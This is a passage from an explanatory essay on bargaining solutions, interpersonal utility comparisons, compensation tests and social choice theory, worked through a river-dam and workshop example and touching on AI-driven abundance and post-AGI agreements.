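*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces contraction independence with *individual monotonicity* and keeps Nash's other axioms. This axiom requires that a party not end up worse off when new options appear and the other parties' aspiration payoffs stay the same.

The Nash rule can violate this. Suppose two people can have scores of (100, 0), (0, 100) or (75, 75), or any lottery among them. The Nash rule picks (75, 75). Then (100, 70) also becomes possible. Neither person's aspiration payoff has changed, and whatever the first person gets, the second can now get at least as much as before. But the Nash rule switches to (100, 70), so the second person loses 5 points because the pair's opportunities improved. With the new option, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses a lottery that gives each person an average of 76.9.

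*Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* points out that no rule that meets Nash's first three axioms can satisfy both contraction independence and monotonicity. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives up contraction independence, so its result depends on extreme options nobody expects to choose. When the insurer lifts its limit, Ana goes from 45.7 days to 61.8, although she still gets far fewer than the 100 days that have just become possible. Someone can therefore gain by adding an extravagant option to the list, which is the same problem that plan D caused for the Borda count.

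The egalitarian rule comes from Kalai (1977), *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. It satisfies *strong monotonicity*, which means that nobody loses when new options appear, whatever happens to the aspiration payoffs. Kıbrıs shows that it is the only symmetric rule that does this while meeting two other conditions. One is that adding a constant to all of a party's scores, including its disagreement score, does not change which option is chosen. The other is a weak form of efficiency, which rules out an option only if some alternative is better for everybody. The weakness matters because the rule compares options only by the smallest gain. It ranks scores of (45, 45, 45) and (45, 45, 80) equally, so in practice it needs a tie-breaker that takes the other parties into account too.

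Its critics object mainly to the axiom it gives up, scale invariance. The utilitarian rule gives that up as well.

### Changing the units and the fallback

Two small changes to the workshop example show what each rule is sensitive to. In the first, a friend offers Ben a bench worth 20 points to him in another workshop, so the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (0, 20). In the second, someone doubles the units of Ben's score, but nothing real changes. The table gives the results in the original units.

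| Rule | Original problem | Ben's fallback is 20 | Ben's units doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (100, 0) | (100, 0) | (50, 37.5) |
| Nash | (57.7, 33.3) | (44.7, 40) | (57.7, 33.3) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (61.8, 30.9) | (47.9, 38.5) | (61.8, 30.9) |
| Egalitarian | (41.4, 41.4) | (26.5, 46.5) | (61.8, 30.9) |

Under the Nash rule, Ana gets 13 fewer days because of the friend's offer, even though Ben never takes it up. Ben would therefore gain from arranging a fallback he does not mean to use, and Ana would gain from getting his friend to withdraw the offer. The offer does not change the utilitarian split, but that split leaves Ben with 0 when he could have 20 by walking away, so he would refuse it. If we restrict the utilitarian rule to splits that Ben would accept, it gives him 20 and Ana 77.5.

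Doubling Ben's scores doesn't change which option the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules pick. It helps Ben under the utilitarian rule, since his gains now look bigger, and hurts him under the egalitarian rule, since he now looks better off. To use either of these last two rules, someone must decide how many of Ben's points equal one of Ana's. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a dichotomy at the core of bargaining theory between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, which treat the scores as "meaningless numbers", and the egalitarian and utilitarian rules, which treat them as measuring something real.

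### Back to the river

If failing to agree would give every stakeholder 0, the Nash, egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules all pick river plan M. The utilitarian rule leaves P, Q and R tied, with totals 15 points higher than M's. The Nash rule picks M because the product of its scores is 91,125, compared with 45,000 for each of the other plans. The egalitarian rule picks M because its lowest score is 45, compared with 10 for the others. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks M because all three stakeholders have an aspiration payoff of 90 and M gives each of them half of it.

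The rules agree on M only if lotteries are excluded. Nash assumed that the parties could also choose lotteries, and an equal lottery over P, Q and R gives everyone an average of 50. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all rank that lottery above M.

The fallback matters even more. Suppose that if talks fail, the farmers can keep using old dams that give them 42, while the city and the fishers get 0. The farmers will now reject Q and N. The gains are 48, 50 and 10 under P, with a product of 24,000, and 3, 45 and 45 under M, with a product of 6,075. The Nash rule therefore switches to P. So does the egalitarian rule, because the smallest gain is 10 under P, 8 under R and 3 under M. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule switches to R, which is better for the fishers than P. Under P, the fishers drop from 45 to 10 because the farmers could fall back on the dams, even though nobody ends up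 using them. Whether this is fair surely depends on how the farmers came to control the dams, and none of the formulas includes that information.

The units of the scores can also change which option a rule picks. With the fallback at 0 again, dividing the fishers' scores by ten breaks the utilitarian tie in favour of P, as before, but makes the egalitarian rule pick R, the fishers' favourite. The Nash rule still picks M.

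### What comparisons buy

An apparent advantage of the Nash rule is that its result doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's utility, so nobody has to compare the fishers' welfare with the farmers'. But for the same reason, the rule can't take account of who needs help. Nash's example was a barter in which Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. In Nash's table, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Nash said the utility scales were arbitrary, so Jack's gain could just as well be written as 50, and the numbers don't show that Bill got the better deal. If Jack were starving and Bill were rich, the rule would still select the same trade as long as their willingness to gamble was unchanged.

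People's judgements about fair division seem to depend on why the recipients differ. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, tested several rules against people's judgements about how to divide goods between two recipients. They kept the numbers the same but changed the explanation for them. When the recipients differed in what they needed, most respondents favoured the worse-off one, as the egalitarian rule would. When they differed only in their tastes, the most common answer was close to the utilitarian one. None of the four rules can account for this change, because each gives the same answer whenever the scores and the disagreement point are the same.

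An outsider could decide how many of the farmers' points equal one of the fishers', the stakeholders could vote on it, or an analyst could set the number in a spreadsheet without drawing attention to it. The stakeholders know their own situation best, but the utilitarian rule gives each of them a reason to exaggerate how much they have at stake, and the egalitarian rule gives each a reason to exaggerate how badly off they are.

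### Harsanyi's theorem

The most influential argument for adding up scores is in Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It has two premises. One is that each person's ranking of gambles, and the ranking that is best for society, both obey *expected utility theory*, so that the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The other extends the Pareto principle to gambles: if two gambles are equally good for everyone, they are equally good for society, and if one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better for society. Harsanyi proved that society's score must then be a weighted sum of the individual scores. (His original version, as Mongin (1994) states it, used only the part about equally good gambles, which does not guarantee that the weights are positive.)

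*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Here it is for Ana and Ben, with W(u₁, u₂) as society's score and W(0, 0) set to 0.

1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ana u₁ and Ben u₂, and tails gives both of them 0. In the second, heads gives Ana u₁ and Ben 0, and tails gives Ana 0 and Ben u₂. Ana has an even chance of u₁ or 0 either way, and Ben has an even chance of u₂ or 0. Both are indifferent, so by the Pareto premise society is too.
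2. By expected utility theory, ½W(u₁, u₂) = ½W(u₁, 0) + ½W(0, u₂). Society's score for the pair is therefore the sum of its scores for each person's part.
3. When Ben gets 0 whatever happens, only Ana has anything at stake, so society has to rank gambles as she does. That makes W(u₁, 0) equal to w₁u₁ for some positive weight w₁. By the same reasoning W(0, u₂) is w₂u₂, and so W(u₁, u₂) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂.

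The theorem does not supply the weights, and in the workshop case the weights determine the split. If each of Ben's points counts w times as much as one of Ana's, and w is at least 1, the best split gives Ana 100/w days. Equal weights give her all 100 days, a weight of 1.73 gives the Nash split, and a weight of 2.41 gives the egalitarian one. Every split that gives Ana any days is best for some weight, so the theorem rules out almost none of the frontier.

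Harsanyi's premises require consistent weights if the weights are meant to reflect how much Ana's and Ben's welfare matters. Someone who follows the Nash rule violates this requirement, because they weight Ben's points by 1.73 before his friend's offer and by 2.24 after it.

The theorem also rules out M. With any positive weights, M's weighted sum is 45 times the total weight, while the sums for P, Q and R average 50 times the total weight, so at least one of them must beat M. Anyone who thinks the region should choose M must reject one of Harsanyi's premises or argue that the scores leave out something important.

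Both premises have serious critics. In step 1, the first coin toss treats Ana and Ben alike, while the second always leaves one of them with nothing. Someone who cares about equality of outcomes may prefer the first, even though Ana and Ben are each indifferent. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the other premise in 1967. If P, Q and R are equally good for society, expected utility theory implies that an equal lottery over them is no better than picking P, but the lottery at least gives the fishers a chance. Supporters of M can appeal to the first objection, but Diamond's helps them less because it favours the lottery.

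Even if the premises are right, equal weights require further assumptions. Mongin (2010) adds an anonymity condition, under which it doesn't matter who is who, and assumes that differences in utility are comparable across people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk instead assume impartiality, meaning that swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. To apply impartiality, someone must be able to tell when a farmer and a fisher are equally well off.

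Sen also pointed out that the scores in Harsanyi's theorem record which gambles are worth taking, and need not be proportional to well-being. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Giving two people 5 units of well-being each produces a total utility of about 4.5, while giving one of them 10 and the other nothing produces about 3.2. Adding up utilities then favours the equal split, although the total well-being is the same. Philosophers call this kind of view *prioritarianism*, because it gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply that the theorem does yield a weighted utilitarian sum, with the weights still undetermined, provided that the utilitarian ranking of outcomes that are certain can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions.

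Harsanyi thought that people who accepted his premises had to act *as if* they compared the welfare of different people, even if they lacked the facts to do it properly. This seems right for a regional government, which implicitly decides how much the fishers' losses count when it chooses P over R by a weighted sum.

### Do people agree on a rule?

People might find it easier to agree on a rule before they know who will gain from it. Harsanyi and Rawls both used this idea, which Rawls called the *veil of ignorance*. Harsanyi argued that people who didn't know their place in society would maximise average welfare, while Rawls thought they would make the worst-off person as well off as possible.

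*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports experiments on this question with students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In the basic experiment, five students read about four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average subject to a guaranteed minimum (a "floor"), or maximise the average subject to a limit on the gap between richest and poorest. They had to pass a test on the principles, then made four practice choices for real money, drawing slips from a bag to find out which income class they were in. The group then discussed the principles for as long as it liked and voted by secret ballot. If all five agreed, their principle determined which income distributions they could be paid from, and chance determined who got which income. If they couldn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

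Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 reached it. The other seven were all in Poland, where the organisers had mistakenly cut off discussion after five minutes. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle (a few of them by majority vote), 78% chose a floor. Ten chose to maximise the average, the principle Harsanyi predicted, and only one chose Rawls's. Students said they wanted to protect people at the bottom without discouraging work or capping what they could earn. One liked the floor because "you're not going to walk away empty".

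Frohlich and Oppenheimer checked whether their set-up had produced this result. They tried larger gaps between high and low incomes, gave some students $40 in advance and framed the outcomes as losses, and in one version removed every mention of justice. The pattern was also similar in Winnipeg and Warsaw, although the Polish students differed from the North Americans in their attitudes to risk and their reasons for taking part. But all the participants were students, and they were playing for sums like $40 rather than a lifetime's income. Groups could also add principles of their own, but the experimenters' list already included an income floor.

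A floor is also incomplete as a rule until someone sets its level. The students' sample problem shows how much the choice of level matters. The averages below assume that the five income classes are equally large.

| Distribution | Lowest income | Average income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $18,200 |

A floor of $12,000 or less leads to distribution 1, as maximising the average does. A floor of $14,000 leads to distribution 3, and one of $15,000 leads to distribution 4, which is Rawls's choice. So the floor principle, which most groups preferred, has Harsanyi's principle at one end and Rawls's at the other, and setting the floor means choosing a point between them. The groups' mean floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American sites and $19,700 in Poland. In the sample problem, the North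 American means would still have led to distribution 1, and no distribution would have met the Polish mean.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, adapted the idea to choosing principles for an AI. They recruited 2,508 people online, mostly in Britain, for five studies. Each participant joined a group of four harvesting trees in separate fields, some much denser than others, with an AI assistant to help. The other three members were computer programs, which participants learned only in the fourth study. The participant chose whether the assistant would help the people with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best. Some participants knew which field they had, and the rest chose behind the veil.

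People behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off. In the first study, their odds of doing so were 9.3 times those of people who knew their field, though with only 239 participants this estimate was very imprecise. In two larger studies, with about 890 participants each, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. In the second of these, participants harvested trees themselves in a real-time game. The effect also appeared when participants knew that the others were bots. But Weidinger and colleagues found no significant effect in the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and left only charts of the results. With 235 participants, that study could have missed a modest effect. Still, it gives some reason to think that whoever words the principles influences which one people choose.

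Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people kept to their choice once they knew their position. They gave participants a new field and asked what they would choose in another, hypothetical round. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept to that choice when switching would have benefited them, compared with 30% of those who had made the same choice knowing their field. Only 29% of the people who had chosen the largest harvest behind the veil kept to it when it no longer suited them. This is encouraging for principles that favour the worst-off, although about a third of the people who chose them behind the veil abandoned them when their interests changed.

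It is less clear why the veil has this effect. Some earlier researchers attributed it to caution, since helping the worst-off also protects you if you turn out to be one of them. In the first study, though, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice behind the veil accounted for 51% of the variation in those choices, while their attitudes to risk accounted for under 7%. That comparison probably overstates the role of fairness, because people gave their explanations afterwards, and "it was fair" is a natural explanation for having helped the worst-off.

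The two sets of experiments seem to conflict, since most of Weidinger and colleagues' participants behind the veil favoured the worst-off and almost none of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups did. The most likely reason is that Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles and no option with a floor. They suggest testing such mixed principles next, and they told PsyPost that the results might differ in other applications and cultures.

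The river stakeholders can't use a veil of ignorance, because the fishers already know that they are the fishers. The two groups might agree that everyone deserves a minimum but disagree about where to set it, with the farmers wanting 10, which P satisfies, and the fishers wanting 45, which only M satisfies. If the farmers want P badly enough, they could try offering the fishers something in return for accepting it.

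## Can the winners compensate the losers?

Suppose the region currently follows plan M and needs the fishers' consent to change it. The farmers would pay up to $24 million to have P instead, and the fishers would accept P for $15 million or more. The city slightly prefers P and pays nothing. If the farmers pay the fishers $20 million, all three stakeholders do better under P than under M. P with that payment is a new option that dominates M, so being able to make side payments changes a group's Pareto frontier.

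In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a policy change passes if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. (Later economists attached Hicks's name to a second test, which a change passes if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give it up.) Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and landowners poorer. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* quotes his view that an economist need only show that the rest of the community could compensate the landowners and still gain. Whether anyone should actually pay them was "a political question". The test appealed to economists because each person decides what sum would make up for their own loss, so it seems to require no interpersonal comparison.

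### A test that approves a move and its reversal

Ana and Ben share a garden. Under plan X they grow beans and Ana gets most of the crop, and under plan Y they grow strawberries and Ben gets most of it. A basket of beans is worth 3 points to Ana and 4 to Ben. A basket of strawberries is worth 5 to Ana and 2 to Ben.

| Plan | Scores (Ana, Ben) | After one basket changes hands |
|---|---|---|
| X, beans | (8, 3) | (5, 7) |
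| Y, strawberries | (4, 6) | (9, 4) |

If they start at X, the Kaldor test approves a move to Y. Ben gains from the move, and he could give Ana a basket of strawberries, which would take them to (9, 4) and leave both better off than at (8, 3). Once they are at Y, the test also approves a move back to X. Ana gains from that move, and she could give Ben a basket of beans, which would take them to (5, 7) and leave both better off than at (4, 6).

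The economist Tibor Scitovsky discovered this kind of reversal in 1941. It depends only on each person's own ranking, not on comparing Ana's points with Ben's. In the garden, strawberries are the better crop if the sharing will favor Ana, and beans are better if it will favor Ben. Kaldor wanted to settle which policy was more productive and leave the sharing to politicians, but here no one can tell which crop is more productive until someone decides how to share the gains.

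Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails. That avoids the contradiction by giving no verdict on X and Y. But Gorman (1955) showed that the repaired test can still give inconsistent judgements when there are more options. Here are three plans, each of which allows only one transfer:

| Plan | Scores | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| T | (2, 6) | (8, 3) |
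| U | (4, 4) | (3, 8) |
| V | (6, 2) | (5, 5) |

U beats T, because (3, 8) is better for both people than (2, 6) and nothing available under T is better for both than (4, 4). By the same reasoning, V beats U and T beats V. The compensation test produces a cycle much like the majority cycle over P, Q and R.

Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter standard in 1950, under which one policy is better than another only if it does better however people share the proceeds. This standard is consistent, but it can't rank the policies in the garden example or in any other case where the best policy depends on who gets what.

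*Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* reports that lawyers and philosophers have used the reversals to challenge cost-benefit analysis, which adds up people's gains and losses in money. The challenge is weak for small projects. The New Palgrave entry explains that the sums are consistent as long as relative prices stay the same, as cost-benefit studies normally assume. A small project such as a footbridge hardly changes relative prices, but economists designed the compensation test for reforms as large as the repeal of the Corn Laws, which changed the price of bread.

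### Payments that nobody makes

Even where the test is consistent, it approves changes that hurt people. In *Welfare Economics*, Waldmann (2014) imagines a country that produces 50 bottles of wine and 40 bolts of cloth. If it opens its borders and specialises in wine, it can have 60 bottles and 50 bolts. There is more of everything, so some way of sharing it would leave everyone better off. But the skilled cloth-makers end up picking grapes for low wages, and Waldmann points out that a merely potential improvement doesn't help them.

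Lozada (2021) shows that a change that increases the total quantity of goods passes the Kaldor test even if the goods end up so badly distributed that everyone is worse off than before. It passes because the test requires only that a good distribution be possible.

Defenders can reply that distribution is a separate problem, which economists should leave to elected politicians. That division of labour is reasonable, but it doesn't justify calling the uncompensated change an improvement. If the region adopts P and the farmers keep their $24 million, the fishers drop from 45 to 10. Anyone who says the region is better off must think the farmers' gain outweighs the fishers' loss. The economist David Friedman accepts this in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics*. He thinks economists should make such comparisons, and that the potential-payment test involves them too, in hidden form.

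Measuring the gains in dollars also favours richer people. The fishers want $15 million to give up M. If the region had started at P, they would have to buy M from the farmers, and they may not have $15 million. Which plan passes the test can therefore depend on who starts with the right to refuse, just as the disagreement point could change the result of a bargaining formula.

Pareto argued in an 1894 article that compensation should count only if someone carries it out (Kemp and Pezanis-Christou 1999). Hicks (1939) was less strict, but he wrote in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* that economic progress without compensation had "accumulated a roll of victims", enough to give sound policy a bad name. He still thought that whether to pay in a particular case was a question of distribution, on which there could be no generally acceptable principle. He advised considering every reform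 together with some scheme of compensation.

### Paying for real

If the farmers actually pay and the fishers freely accept, most of these objections disappear. Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* treats a voluntary contract as the real test of an improvement, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants the state to reallocate resources without one. But many worthwhile deals never happen.

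Money cannot make up for some losses. Fishers who think of the river as their home and their grandchildren's livelihood may refuse any sum the farmers could raise, in which case P also fails the test. Boston parents faced a milder version of this problem in 2017, when a computer-generated timetable would have moved many children's school day to hours that did not suit their families.

It can also be hard to work out whom to pay. Landowners were easy to find in 1846, but the losers from free trade in cloth include weavers, the innkeepers who served them and the apprentices who would have taken up the trade. Some of the weavers would have gone out of business anyway. A fund that demands proof of loss will miss people who can't supply it, but without that requirement it will pay many people who lost nothing. Raising the money has a cost too. Hicks noted that almost any compensation, such as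 a change in taxes, affects production, and he expected this to rule out many reforms with small benefits.

Then there is the problem of finding out how much people have really lost. Only the fishers know that they would accept $15 million, and they have every reason to ask for more. The farmers have every reason to offer less than $24 million. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can fully overcome this. Their theorem concerns a seller with one item and a single possible buyer. Each privately knows what the item is worth to them, the two values are statistically independent, and each can fall anywhere within a continuous range. If the ranges overlap, no procedure has an equilibrium with all three of these properties:

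- The sale goes through whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, and only then.
- Each party, whatever its value, expects to do at least as well as by staying out.
- Nobody else has to put in money.

(An equilibrium is a situation in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone.)

Here the fishers are the seller, and the item is their consent to P. One way to get honest reports is to charge the farmers the loss that the fishers report and pay the fishers the gain that the farmers report. Each side's report then helps decide whether the deal happens, but not how much that side pays or receives if it does, so neither gains by lying. But the farmers pay $15 million and the fishers receive $24 million, so an outsider has to supply the other $9 million, which is the entire net benefit of the deal. The theorem implies that no scheme can avoid a subsidy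 without giving up one of the other two properties.

Without a subsidy, some deals that could benefit both sides fail. Suppose each side knows only that the other's figure is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $40 million. Both submit sealed bids, and if the farmers' offer is at least as high as the fishers' demand, the deal goes through and the farmers pay the midpoint. In the best-known equilibrium, the fishers demand $20 million and the farmers offer about $19.3 million, so the region keeps M. Deals go through only when the farmers' gain exceeds the fishers' loss by at least $10 million. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no unsubsidised procedure does better on average in this case. The sealed-bid procedure still captures about 84% of the possible gains.

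A government could force both sides to take part. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that, with forced participation, some schemes always choose the efficient option and balance their budget. But some participants can expect to end up worse off than if nothing had changed, which compensation was supposed to prevent.

With more people, hold-outs become a problem. If the deal needs the consent of 200 separate fishing families, each can refuse to sign until it gets a larger share. Some writers hope AI will help. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* discusses a proposal by Seb Krier of Google DeepMind for "Coasean bargaining at scale", named after the economist Ronald Coase, in which AI agents negotiate for the people they represent. These agents could find many deals that people now miss because negotiating takes too long. But they would not remove the incentive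 to overstate a loss, and an agent acting for the fishers would presumably also ask for $20 million.

### Drexler's Paretotopia

Bargaining over shares may matter less when there is much more to share. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could multiply the world's resources about a thousandfold, and that this prospect would give rivals a strong reason to cooperate. He calls outcomes in which everyone gains a great deal "Paretotopia". A 2024 article with the same title develops the argument.

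The argument has several premises. The expansion must be so fast that people can weigh it up in a single decision, and they must understand it in advance. Extra resources must matter less the more one has, which Drexler represents by making utility the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling adds the same utility. Trying to grab a larger share must carry a real risk of conflict. It must be possible to build defences good enough that one party's wealth does not threaten another's security.

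The table shows the effect on someone who starts with half of all resources. The scores are base-10 logarithms, so a one-point gain means having ten times as much as at the start.

| Final share | Total grows by 50% | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.43 | +3.26 |
| 50% | +0.18 | +3.00 |
| 10% | −0.52 | +2.30 |

A party whose share falls from 50% to 10% is worse off than before if total resources grow by 50%, but has 200 times what it started with if they grow a thousandfold. Drexler illustrates the second case with a future in which billionaires could build starships while the poorest people had only orbital spacecraft.

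But taking 90% instead of 50% adds the same 0.26 points in both columns, so under logarithmic utility, growth alone does not make greed less rewarding. The 2024 article acknowledges this in a footnote, but replies that most people would care more about doubling an ordinary income than about doubling a vast windfall. Growth does increase how much a conflict could destroy. Suppose a failed grab leaves the aggressor back where it started. With 50% growth, the grab is worth trying unless its chance of failure is above 59%. With thousandfold growth, about an 8% chance of failure is enough to deter it. But if the loser of the conflict would still get 10% of the enlarged total, the threshold is about 27% in both cases, so the extra wealth has no deterrent effect.

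So the argument is strongest when fighting would put the new wealth itself at risk. That is plausible for a war between great powers and less plausible for a lawsuit, a lobbying campaign or a quiet takeover.

Diminishing returns may also fail at the very high levels of wealth where the argument relies on them. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about the long-term future from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that very rich people may turn to whichever of their desires fade most slowly as their resources grow. Someone who wants to create as many happy beings as possible, for example, would always want another galaxy. If utility is proportional to resources, a party with a 60% chance of winning everything prefers that gamble to an equal split, however large the total. It might accept a guaranteed 60% instead, but then each party's share depends on its chance of winning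 a fight.

### Rank, threats and broken promises

Some goods can't become abundant. *Priority and Position* calls a good *positional* if increasing its supply can't help those with less unless their relative position changes. Political power is the standard example, since doubling everyone's votes changes nothing. Cato Unbound's *Nye on Positional Goods and the Paradox of Growth* (2009) discusses the economist John Nye's idea that growth can reduce real inequality while people feel it rising, because they care about status and positional goods stay scarce. Drexler answers that poverty could disappear while everyone keeps their present rank. This might satisfy the people at the top, but their dispute over rank with people who want to rise is like dividing the $90. He also grants that the value some people place on power over others "remains problematic".

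Large gains also give people something to extort. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, the world is worse by his standards than if Alice had never been there. Compensation schemes are vulnerable to the same tactic, because a rule that pays people to stop doing harm rewards them for getting into a position to do it. Forethought doubts that every side would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

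Losers may not be able to trust winners to share their gains as promised. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a case in which the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources and have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage from AI. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser would keep 1. With logarithmic utility, that gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, so both should much prefer an agreement that gives them 5,000 each. An equal split stays attractive to both unless one side is more than about 92% sure of winning. But a side that becomes that sure after signing has a strong reason to break the agreement, and no higher authority can stop it.

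Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow in step so that neither can pull ahead, each bind AI systems to enforce the terms, or jointly build an enforcer. It is, on balance, hopeful that some mixture would work, although nobody has tested these mechanisms. Even an honest distribution can go wrong later. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders ended up with the wealth.

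### Trading across moral views

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes exchanges that leave both parties thinking that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter. He agrees to recycle if she stops littering, and neither has to change their mind about what matters.

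With much larger resources, the gains could be enormous. Forethought imagines that most people want a pleasant, recognisably human society, and that a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each would get almost everything it hoped for. Some groups could also share the same resources. If one cares about bliss and another about wisdom, they might agree to create beings who have both.

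Such trades work best when people want different things. Two groups that both want all available resources for incompatible purposes have little to offer each other, and people with similar values sometimes find it harder to trade than people with different values do. In another of Forethought's examples, two people both think worship is supremely important but disagree about which god to worship, and either of them could make a better deal with an environmentalist than with the other.

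Moral trade also requires people to accept a bad outcome in one place in return for a good one elsewhere, which many moral convictions do not allow. A fisher who wants healthy rivers might accept P if the farmers paid to restore two others. A fisher who believes this river is sacred and must not be dammed has no reason to accept that offer, however rich the farmers become.

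## Is it neutral to treat every efficient option as equally good?

Votes, formulas and payments all leave somebody with a complaint, so an adviser to the region might prefer not to pick a plan. The adviser would report that everybody prefers M to N but that the stakeholders disagree about everything else, and would treat P, Q, R and M as equally acceptable. This approach is itself a rule for turning individual preferences into a group judgement, even though it seems to favour nobody, and social choice theorists have worked out its consequences.

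### Ties and unranked options

The rule has two versions, and both rank one option above another only when it is a Pareto improvement. When people's preferences conflict, the *Pareto-extension rule*, which Amartya Sen studied around 1970, ranks the options as equal, while the *strong Pareto rule* leaves them unranked. In the river table, both rules rank M above N. The other nine pairs of plans are tied under the Pareto-extension rule and unranked under the strong Pareto rule.

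The ties can't mean that the options are equally good. N ties with P because the fishers prefer N and the others prefer P. P ties with M for a similar reason. If N were as good as P, and P as good as M, then N would be as good as M, which everybody denies. Or suppose engineers improve Q so that every stakeholder gains one point. If P and Q had been equally good, the improved Q would be better than P. But the farmers still prefer P, so the two still tie under the rule. Philosophers use this "small improvement argument" to show that two options can fail to be equally good even though neither is better.

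If the adviser ranked the four efficient plans equally and put N below them all, P would rank above N only while M was on the list. That would violate Arrow's independence condition, as does deleting the dominated plans before ranking the rest.

Leaving the plans unranked is therefore more accurate than calling them equally good. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, also find it more attractive, because a group has better reason to be consistent than to have an opinion about everything. The distinction makes little difference to choosing a plan. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, notes that if nobody is indifferent between any two options, both rules leave the same options unbeaten. In the river example, those are P, Q, R and M.

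### Why everybody gets a veto

The philosopher Frederic Schick had proposed escaping Arrow's theorem by allowing ties like the ones above, which don't carry over from pair to pair. In the academic year 1969–70, another philosopher, Allan Gibbard, proved that this leads to a "dilemma as embarrassing as Arrow's", though his paper, *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard 2014), stayed unpublished for more than four decades. If the group's strict preferences are still transitive and Arrow's other conditions hold, the method must be what Gibbard called a *liberum veto oligarchy*, after the right of any single member of the old Polish parliament to block its business.

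An oligarchy here is a group of people whose unanimous strict preference between two options becomes society's, whatever anyone else wants. Each member also has a *veto*, meaning that society never ranks an option above one that the member strictly prefers. Weymark showed that an oligarchy also arises if society's ranking must be fully transitive but may leave some pairs of options unranked.

| What the group's ranking must be like | Who has the power | When two of them disagree | If everyone must count equally |
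|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, but ties need not carry over | An oligarchy | The options tie | Pareto-extension rule |
| Fully transitive, but with gaps allowed | An oligarchy | The options are unranked | Strong Pareto rule |
| Complete and fully transitive | A dictator | Does not arise | No method exists |

A dictator is an oligarchy with one member. The last column adds two conditions. The first is that it must not matter who holds which preferences, so the oligarchy has to include everyone. The second is a stronger Pareto condition, under which an option wins if somebody prefers it and nobody objects. With these additions, only the rules in the table remain, as Sen had already proved for his own rule. Weymark notes that reporting cardinal scores doesn't help either, as long as nobody compares them across people.

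The river rankings are enough to show how the proof works.

1. As in Arrow's proof, the set of all three stakeholders is decisive, because the group must respect unanimity. Suppose that no smaller set is.
2. Everybody prefers M to N, so the group puts M above N.
3. Now suppose the group puts P above M, against the wishes of the fishers. Strict preference is transitive, so the group must also put P above N.
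4. But only the farmers and the city prefer P to N. They would have prevailed over the fishers on one pair, and the first step of Arrow's proof would then make them decisive about every pair. That contradicts step 1.

So the fishers can stop the group from ranking P above M. By independence, they can do this however people rank N. The same argument shows that every member of the smallest decisive set has a veto over every pair.

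To prove from here that there must be a dictator, Arrow assumed that the group must rank Q either below P or at least as high as P, and that if Q ties with P and P ranks above R, then Q also ranks above R. The strong Pareto rule doesn't satisfy the first assumption, and the Pareto-extension rule doesn't satisfy the second.

*Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) proves that somebody still has a veto under a weaker version of independence, when there are at least four options and the group's ranking is transitive but can leave some pairs unranked.

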